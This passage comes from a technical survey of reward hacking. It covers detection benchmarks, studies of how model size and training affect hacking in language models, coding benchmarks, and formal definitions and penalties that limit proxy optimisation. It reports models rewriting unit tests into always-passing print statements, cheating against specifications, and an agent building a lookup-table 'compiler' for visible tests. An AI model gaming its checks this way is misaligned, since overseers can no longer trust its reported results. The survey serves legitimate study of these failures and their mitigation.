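The measurement is also limited because all 30 runs follow the same policy, so the correlation reflects chance differences between runs rather than the effect of changing the policy. Under any fixed COVID policy, for instance, a severe outbreak will tend to lower the score whether or not the score includes political cost. We therefore can't tell from the correlation whether an agent could raise its proxy score by switching to a politically costly policy.

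### Detecting bad policies without the true reward

Phase transitions are hard to predict from earlier trends, and the true reward may be impractical to measure often. Pan and colleagues therefore proposed a detection task called Polynomaly. A detector receives a trusted policy, which people have checked and found acceptable, and must decide whether another policy is acceptable. The trusted policies came from small or medium-sized networks.

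The baseline detectors run the unknown policy and at regular intervals compare the action probabilities that the two policies assign in the current state. They measure each difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence or the Hellinger distance, both standard ways to compare probability distributions. They then take the mean or the range of the differences over the run. The table gives each detector's AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen problematic policy as more anomalous than a randomly chosen acceptable one, which is 50 percent for a detector that guesses.

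| Subtask | Policies (problematic) | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, misweighting | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merge, scope | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merge, ontological | 23 (7) | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, misweighting | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| COVID, ontological | 13 (6) | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector scored below 60 percent on at least one subtask. The range detector was the best on COVID and the worst on the scope error, so a designer would need to know the type of failure in advance to choose the right detector.

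The samples are also very small. Seven problematic and three acceptable policies form 21 pairs, so a score of 81.0 percent means the detector ordered 17 pairs correctly, and 76.2 percent means 16. One author labelled the policies by comparing their true rewards, and the benchmark leaves out the ambiguous ones, which probably makes the task easier. The labels also do not fully match the main results. Most policies in both misweighting subtasks are labelled problematic, even though larger networks did no worse under one of the two misweighted traffic proxies, presumably because a policy can score badly for reasons unrelated to network size.

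### Language models trained on the same flawed reward

In their 2022 experiments, Pan and colleagues trained networks from scratch, whereas a language model has already learned a great deal when reinforcement learning begins. There are two ways to study whether more capable language models do more reward hacking. One, closer to the 2022 experiments, varies only the size of the model and keeps the flawed reward and training method fixed. The other compares released models, which addresses a different question because those models also differ in how their developers trained them.

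*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) reports an experiment of the first kind, on programming problems. The proxy reward was the share of tests passed in an incomplete test suite with three known loopholes. One loophole let a program pass tests by returning an object that counts as equal to any expected answer. The true reward came from a complete test suite. A solution counted as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on the proxy and below 0.1 on the true reward.

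After training, the hack rate was 0.08 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 0.48 at 7 billion and 0.65 at 14 billion. Three model families at 7 to 8 billion parameters had rates between 0.45 and 0.50, so the result does not depend on one developer's models. Three sizes are too few to locate a threshold. The reported scores also suggest that the 7-billion model was a base model and the 14-billion model was already instruction-tuned, so size may not explain all of the increase between them.

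As in Pan and colleagues' experiments, the 14-billion-parameter model's proxy and true pass rates diverged during training. The proxy rate climbed to 0.86, while the true rate peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12. Here, though, a set of questions gave advance warning. At each stage of training, Beigi and colleagues showed the model a fixed set of hacked solutions and asked whether each one solved the task, whether a limited test would accept it, and why. Two other language models graded the answers. The share of solutions for which all three answers received high grades passed 0.35 about 40 steps before sustained hacking began. Versions of the model that did well on these questions while hacking less than 5 percent of the time were hacking 37 percent of the time 20 steps later. The method has so far worked only with loopholes that the researchers already knew about.

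In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found instead that larger models hacked the reward less often. They trained models to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones, using a reward that checked only the form of the answer and strongly favoured refusal. A much larger model judged the results. The hack rate fell from 42.6 percent at 2 billion parameters to 33.2 percent at 4 billion, 19.1 percent at 8 billion and 18.3 percent at 32 billion. Even so, the judge rated 54.9 percent of the largest model's answers worse than the ones that model gave before reinforcement learning.

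When Yao and colleagues added a check against reference answers to the reward, the hack rate fell at every model size, to 25.5 percent for the smallest model and 11.9 percent for the largest. The effect of model size also depended on the training algorithm. In a stress test that heavily rewarded one exact refusal phrase, the hack rate under an algorithm called DAPO fell from 67.2 percent at 2 billion parameters to 45.5 percent at 8 billion, but under another, RLOO, it stayed at 67 to 68 percent.

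In the text gridworlds of Çağatan and Zhao, model size made little difference to reward hacking. Models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters all learned the back-and-forth exploit in the boat race. For both the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models, the observed reward settled near 22 and the hidden true score near 0, whereas completing laps would have earned a true score of about 50. In a second grid, a shortcut carries a penalty that the agent sees only when a supervisor is present. The 14-billion-parameter model earned a higher observed reward and a higher true score there than the 7-billion-parameter model, but the observed reward exceeded the true score by about 15 points for both models.

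An experiment by Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, suggests why these results differ. They trained two models of 3 and 4 billion parameters on programming problems and gave them permission to rewrite the function that tests their code. Training went through three phases:

1. In roughly the first 10 steps, the models often rewrote the tests but gained little, because their new tests still contained checks that their own solutions failed.
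2. Until about step 25, they mostly tried to solve the problems honestly, with limited success.
3. After that, they returned to rewriting the tests, now replacing the checks with print statements that always pass.

The reward was 0.5 for code that compiles plus 3 for passing all the tests. If an honest solution passes with probability p and a rewritten test passes with probability q, the expected rewards for code that compiles are 0.5 + 3p and 0.5 + 3q, so training should favour hacking when q is larger than p. Wu and Tang tested the role of honest reward in two ways. On easier problems, the model that was better at solving them stayed honest, while the weaker one still went back to hacking. When they limited how many correct solutions could count towards each training update, both models returned to hacking sooner.

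More capability can raise both p and q, so the overall effect depends on which rises faster. Exploiting the loopholes in Beigi and colleagues' tests takes some programming skill, so a small model would have more trouble doing it. Refusing to answer takes almost no skill, so even the smallest model in Yao and colleagues' experiment could do it. This difference would explain the opposite trends, but neither group tested that explanation.

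### Comparing released models

Released models differ in size, training data, reinforcement learning and many other ways, so *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations fail, does not infer any general effect of scale from their hacking rates. The available benchmarks also measure different things and show conflicting trends.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, gave models programming tasks whose tests contradict the written specification and told them to follow the specification, so a model could pass only by cheating. On tasks based on real software projects, more capable models generally cheated more, and GPT-5, the strongest model tested, cheated 54 percent of the time when the tests also contradicted each other. But Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older and weaker Sonnet 3.7. Instructions affected cheating rates more than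 capability did. On a set of shorter problems, stricter wording cut GPT-5's rate from 92 percent to 1 percent.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026), a benchmark first released in November 2025, places each problem in a folder where the model can read and edit the tests. Most of the problems have honest solutions. The revised version, which adds newer models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, shows no significant trend in hacking by model release date, although rates fell over time among Anthropic's reasoning models. Gabor and colleagues caution that the benchmark has stayed the same, so models may have learned to solve its problems and now hack on harder tasks instead.

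Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) report in *SpecBench* that stronger models hack less. They asked coding agents to build 30 systems, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests checked whether those features worked together. The researchers measured hacking as the gap between the two pass rates. This gap was smaller for models with higher scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test. Its upper range grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size.

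This is weak evidence that capability reduces hacking. Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, so the gap is close to the share of hidden tests that a model fails, and a model that programs better will fail fewer of them. Zhao and colleagues found that deliberate exploits were rare and that most failures came from features that did not work together. One agent produced a clear exploit, a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up stored answers to the visible tests, passing 97 percent of them and none of the hidden ones. The search procedure running the agent had selected it over an earlier, genuine compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones.

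Comparing models with a shared origin gives better evidence about training. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks and found exploit rates from 0 to 13.9 percent. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share a pretrained model, but R1-Zero's later training consisted mainly of reinforcement learning. V3 exploited the tasks 0.6 percent of the time and R1-Zero 13.9 percent. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning and found that the exploit rate rose by 32 to 170 percent. Some of that increase may come from added skill, since the earlier models sometimes could not get far enough in the complicated tasks to exploit them. Letting a finished model reason for longer had a weaker effect in the same paper. All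 six models tested this way exploited more at high reasoning effort than at low, but the error bars overlapped for three of them.

Low reward hacking rates on a standard benchmark may not carry over to harder tasks. Thaman found that models with almost no exploits on the standard tasks had higher rates on more difficult versions, and suggests that their training suppresses exploits only while the models can still find an honest solution.

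## Definitions based on how closely a proxy tracks the true reward

Hackability is a yes-or-no property, and almost every imperfect proxy has it once an agent can act at random, so a designer can't use it to judge which of two flawed proxies is safer. Later definitions measure how far a proxy is from the true reward and how much an agent can safely optimise it at that distance.

### The angle between two rewards

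*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) measures how closely a proxy tracks the true reward by the angle between them. It treats each reward function as a vector with one entry for each action in each state. Some differences between two such vectors never affect how policies rank, because the environment limits the possible visit counts, meaning how often a policy takes each action in each state. The paper removes these differences by projecting both vectors onto the space of achievable visit counts before measuring the angle. The two rewards rank all policies identically at 0 degrees and in opposite orders at 180 degrees.

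The achievable visit counts form a polytope, a solid with flat faces whose corners correspond to deterministic policies. Return is linear in visit counts, so each reward has one fixed direction in which its return rises fastest. Training moves roughly in that direction for the proxy reward.

For example, a robot might decide at random whether to clean the attic and whether to clean the bedroom. Each of its policies is a point in a square whose coordinates are the two cleaning probabilities. The proxy reward is 1 for cleaning the attic and 0.5 for cleaning the bedroom. The true reward is also 1 for the attic, but −0.5 for the bedroom, because a baby is asleep there. The angle between the two rewards is 53 degrees. Training starts at 50 percent for each room and raises the attic probability twice as fast as the bedroom probability. When they reach 100 and 75 percent, the true return has risen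 from 0.25 to 0.625. The attic probability can go no higher, so training then moves along the edge of the square, raising only the bedroom probability. As that reaches 100 percent, the proxy return keeps rising but the true return falls to 0.5.

The first stretch of training always raises the true return if training starts inside the polytope and the angle is below 90 degrees. After each later turn, the true return may fall, but this is less likely when the angle is small.

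To see how often this happens, Karwowski and colleagues generated grids, trees and random environments with up to 512 states. They drew pairs of random rewards, blended each pair to make proxies at various distances from the true reward, and optimised each proxy with increasing pressure. The true return fell from an earlier peak in 19.3 percent of the experiments, which produced 30,400 data points in total. Nearly all of these pairs would count as hackable under the 2022 definition, so the true return did not drop this way for most hackable pairs. But the figure depends on this sampling method, and people do not design proxies by blending random rewards.

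### Stopping before the true return falls

The same geometry gives a rule for when to stop optimizing the proxy. Suppose the designer believes that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. By Corollary 1 of Karwowski and colleagues, the designer should stop as soon as the proxy return gained per unit of distance in visit counts falls below sin θ times the length of the projected proxy. Below that threshold, the next step would reduce the return of at least one reward within θ of the proxy, while above it the step would not reduce the return of any of them.

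In the robot example, the slope is 1.12 on the first stretch and 0.5 after the turn. With θ at 53 degrees, the threshold is 0.89, so training stops at the turn, where the true return peaks. The paper's pseudocode appears to reverse the inequality, since its loop continues only while the slope is at or below the threshold.

The rule prevented a drop in every experiment, but it lost 10 to 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. It stops when any reward within the angle θ would fall, even if the true reward would have kept rising. If the robot's proxy had been correct, a designer who allowed for an angle of 53 degrees would have stopped at a return of 1.375 instead of 1.5. If the real angle is larger than θ, the guarantee does not hold.

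### Correlation under a base policy

The projected angle gives equal weight to all achievable behaviour, including behaviour that nobody expects. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue in *Correlated Proxies* that designers choose a proxy because it tracks their goal on the behaviour they have in mind. The paper represents that behaviour with a base policy, such as typical human driving or a language model before reinforcement learning.

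Under one definition, a proxy is r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy has a lower true return than the base policy. The proxy is hackable if this happens for some policy that maximises it.

The two rewards can differ by any amount where the base policy never goes. If a learned reward's mean squared error on the base policy's behaviour is at most 10 percent of the true reward's variance, r is at least 0.9.

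Theorem 5.1 gives a lower bound on the change in true return when an agent moves from the base policy to another policy π. Visit counts are scaled here to add up to 1, and each return is measured in standard deviations of its reward under the base policy:

true gain ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain − √(1 − r²) · √χ²]

The chi-squared divergence χ² measures how far the visit counts have moved:

χ² = Σ (d_π(s, a) − d_base(s, a))² / d_base(s, a), summed over all states and actions.

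Dividing by the base policy's visit count heavily penalizes π for doing more of what the base policy rarely does. The theorem does not apply if π does anything the base policy never does.

Suppose r is 0.6, and the base policy splits its time 50/50 between two kinds of situation while the new policy splits it 75/25. Then χ² is 0.25 and √χ² is 0.5. A shift of this size can change the average of any quantity by at most 0.5 standard deviations, so the proxy gain cannot exceed 0.5. The part of the proxy that the true reward does not explain has a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.36) = 0.8, so it can contribute at most 0.4. If the proxy gain is 0.45, at least 0.05 must come from the true reward, and dividing by r gives a guaranteed true gain of about 0.08. If the proxy gain is 0.35, the theorem allows a true loss of up to about 0.08.

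Laidlaw and colleagues' result is closely related to Karwowski and colleagues' early-stopping rule. Both require the proxy gain per unit of distance to exceed the sine of the angle between the proxy and the true reward. The cosine of this angle is the correlation, so a correlation of 0.6 corresponds to an angle of 53 degrees, whose sine is 0.8. Karwowski and colleagues measure ordinary distance between successive policies, while Laidlaw and colleagues measure distance from the base policy and weight it by how rare each behaviour is.

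### Penalising changes in visit counts

Laidlaw and colleagues turn the bound into a training method that maximises the proxy return minus a multiple of √χ². Since they cannot calculate visit counts directly in large environments, they train a second network to distinguish the two policies' behaviour and use its output to estimate the ratio between their visit counts.

Developers of language models usually penalize the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies' action probabilities instead. This penalty differs from the proposed one in two ways, either of which can allow reward hacking.

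The first is that it compares actions instead of visit counts. Suppose an agent in a good state has a 1 percent chance at each step of moving permanently to a bad state. With a discount factor of 0.99, it spends about half of its discounted time in each. Doubling the chance of leaving to 2 percent barely changes the action probabilities, but the good state's share falls to about a third. Laidlaw and colleagues use such an environment to prove that no penalty from a broad family of action-level divergences can guarantee an improvement in true return. In the glucose task, giving slightly less insulin at each decision eventually takes the patient far outside the healthy range.

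Second, KL divergence grows more slowly than χ² as behaviour becomes rarer under the base policy. Raising the share of time spent in some situation from 1 percent under the base policy to 50 percent gives a KL divergence of 1.6 and a χ² of 24. If the share starts at 0.01 percent instead, KL divergence is 3.9 and χ² is about 2,500.

This matters most when the proxy's errors have a heavy tail. Suppose the base model gives an answer with a proxy reward above x with probability x^−2.5, and the highest scores are due to error. Answers scoring above 10,000 then appear once in ten billion tries. A policy that gives them 1 percent of the time raises the average proxy reward by about 100 at a KL divergence of only 0.17. Giving answers that score above 1,000,000 in 0.1 percent of cases raises it by about 1,000 at a KL divergence of 0.03. Limiting KL divergence therefore does not limit how much proxy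 reward the policy can gain from errors. In the same two cases, √χ² is about 1,000 and 32,000, so with r at 0.6 the penalty in Theorem 5.1 is much larger than the gain.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in five environments. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, in thousands for traffic and glucose. Higher values are better.

| Training | Traffic | COVID | Glucose | Language model | Tomato grid |
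|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Action-level KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Action-level χ² | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| State-action KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | same as action level | 6.86 |
| State-action χ² | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | same as action level | 9.17 |
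| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not run | 8.54 |

Training on the proxy without a penalty did worse than the base policy in every environment. Penalising visit counts beat penalising actions in all four environments where the two penalties differ. The two penalties are equivalent for a language model that gives a single answer to each prompt, but not in general for agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

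In the language-model task, a reward model with 70 million parameters served as the proxy and one with 8 billion as the true reward. The χ² penalty gave a slightly higher median score than the KL penalty and more reliable results. Another model compared the trained models' answers with the base model's. In all five runs, the model trained with the χ² penalty won between 52 and 54 percent of the time. With the KL penalty, the range was 12 to 54 percent, because the model in one run hacked the proxy.

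These results use the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, which a designer normally can't observe. Performance depends heavily on this strength. In traffic, a state-action χ² penalty a quarter as strong as the best one gave −54.35, almost as bad as no penalty. In the glucose task, the strongest χ² penalty tested gave −113.3, worse than the base policy, although a strong penalty should be safe in theory. The theorem assumes exact visit counts, which the method can only estimate. In the COVID task, staying close to the base policy also lost most of the improvement from training on the true reward.

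### How much depends on the base policy

The correlation between a proxy and the true reward depends on the behaviour used to measure it. Laidlaw and colleagues found that average velocity correlated positively with short commutes under a model of human driving. In Pan and colleagues' merging task, the same kind of proxy correlated negatively with the true reward.

Neither paper explains why the correlation changes sign, but the measurements differ in two ways. Laidlaw and colleagues compared individual moments of human-like driving, in which congestion both slows cars and lengthens commutes. Pan and colleagues compared whole runs of their trained agent, which could hold a car on the ramp, and this probably accounts for the negative correlation. Under the new definition, velocity would count as a proxy if the base policy were human driving, but possibly not if it were the trained agent.

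The glucose results also need care, because Laidlaw and colleagues swap the proxy and true rewards that Pan and colleagues used in 2022. They use the cost of treatment as the proxy and the patient's health risk as the true reward. Their policy without a penalty fails in a way most people would recognise as harmful, but the improvement in the table is not evidence about the failure that Pan and colleagues reported.

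When the base policy is weak, the definition can fail to count an obvious exploit as reward hacking. Suppose the base policy has a true return of 10, an honest solution would earn 100, and the trained agent exploits a loophole and earns 20. This is not reward hacking under the definition, because the agent still beats the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues set the threshold at the base policy's true return because a designer whose trained agent falls below it might as well have used the base policy. That is a sensible standard for deciding whether training was worthwhile, but it does not show whether the agent did what the designer intended.

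### Preparing for the worst correlated reward

Theorem 5.1 gives a lower bound on the true gain, which may be lower than the real worst case. In April 2026, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, worked out the worst case itself. They consider every reward that has correlation r with the proxy under the base policy, holding its mean and standard deviation fixed, and train the agent to do as well as possible under the least favourable one. If g is the proxy gain in standard deviations, the worst-case true gain is

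r · g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²).

Geometrically, the change of policy is a vector of length √χ², with a component g along the proxy and a component √(χ² − g²) perpendicular to it. The worst true reward tilts as far against the perpendicular component as the correlation allows.

With r at 0.6 and √χ² at 0.5, a proxy gain of 0.45 now guarantees a true gain of 0.096 instead of 0.083. Both formulas give zero at a proxy gain of 0.4, so the same changes are certain to do no harm under either, and only the size of the gain or loss differs. Karwowski and colleagues had already derived an objective of the same form for all rewards within a given angle, without weighting by a base policy.

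In the same five environments, Liu and colleagues found that their method had a better worst-case return than the earlier one and remained competitive on the true reward. The better worst-case return is unsurprising, since the method maximises that quantity. Part of the gap also came from the second network. When they trained that network more thoroughly, the earlier method improved and spent less time in situations the base policy never visits.

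A variant assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as commute time and acceleration. The worst-case weights then show which features a policy neglects. This variant lost some of its advantage when the true reward included features missing from training. Both versions require choosing a value for r, which ranged from 0.3 in the traffic experiment to 0.9 in the glucose experiment.

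### Judging one update at a time

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, June 2026) defines an update from one policy to the next as inducing reward hacking if it raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. This definition needs neither a correlation nor a base policy. It uses the same inequalities that define a hackable pair, but applies them only to changes made in training, so policies that the agent never reaches do not count.

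Since the true return is unknown, Opryshko and colleagues estimate it with a learned model of reward and future value. When the reward for a new experience differs enough from the model's prediction, the method simulates the same amount of further training with and without that experience. It keeps the experience only if the estimated return is at least as high with it as without it. If the estimates are always within ε of the true return, accepting an experience can lower the simulated policy's true return by at most 2ε compared with leaving it out. This bound applies to each decision separately, not to the total loss over many decisions.

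The method performed about as well as training on the true reward in four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks. It depends on initial data free of hacking, from which the model learns what normal success looks like. Random behaviour provided good enough data for the robot tasks because it rarely triggered the exploits. The researchers collected the gridworld data in versions with the exploit removed, which a designer could do only after finding the exploit. They also supplied a model of the environment for the tomato grid that the bucket could not distort.

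### Three hard cases

The definitions give different results even when a model only chooses one of three answers. In the first case, the proxy is the negative of the true reward. In the second, the true rewards are 1, 0.1 and 0 and the proxy rewards are 1, 0 and 0.1, so the proxy ranks the two bad answers in the wrong order. In both cases, the base policy chooses at random.

In the third case, an honest answer has a true reward of 1 and a proxy reward of 0.8, an exploit has a true reward of 0.5 and a proxy reward of 1, and a poor answer has 0 for both. The base policy gives the poor answer 80 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent, for a true return of 0.15. A model that always uses the exploit has a true return of 0.5. The table shows whether each definition counts the case as hackable or as reward hacking. The row for Li and colleagues applies their test for combined rewards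 to a single proxy.

| Definition | Negated proxy | Two bad answers misordered | Exploit that beats the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skalse and colleagues: some change of policy raises one return and lowers the other | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Li and colleagues: the proxy's best policy loses to one with a lower proxy return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Karwowski and colleagues: true return falls from its peak as pressure rises | Unclear: their formula registers a fall, but their description requires a rise first | No | Yes |
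| Laidlaw and colleagues: a correlated proxy leads to a true return below the base policy's | No, because the correlation is negative | No | No |
| Opryshko and colleagues: an update raises proxy return and lowers true return | Yes, for every update that raises the proxy return | Only if an update mainly shifts from the better bad answer to the worse one | Yes, for updates that mainly replace the honest answer with the exploit |
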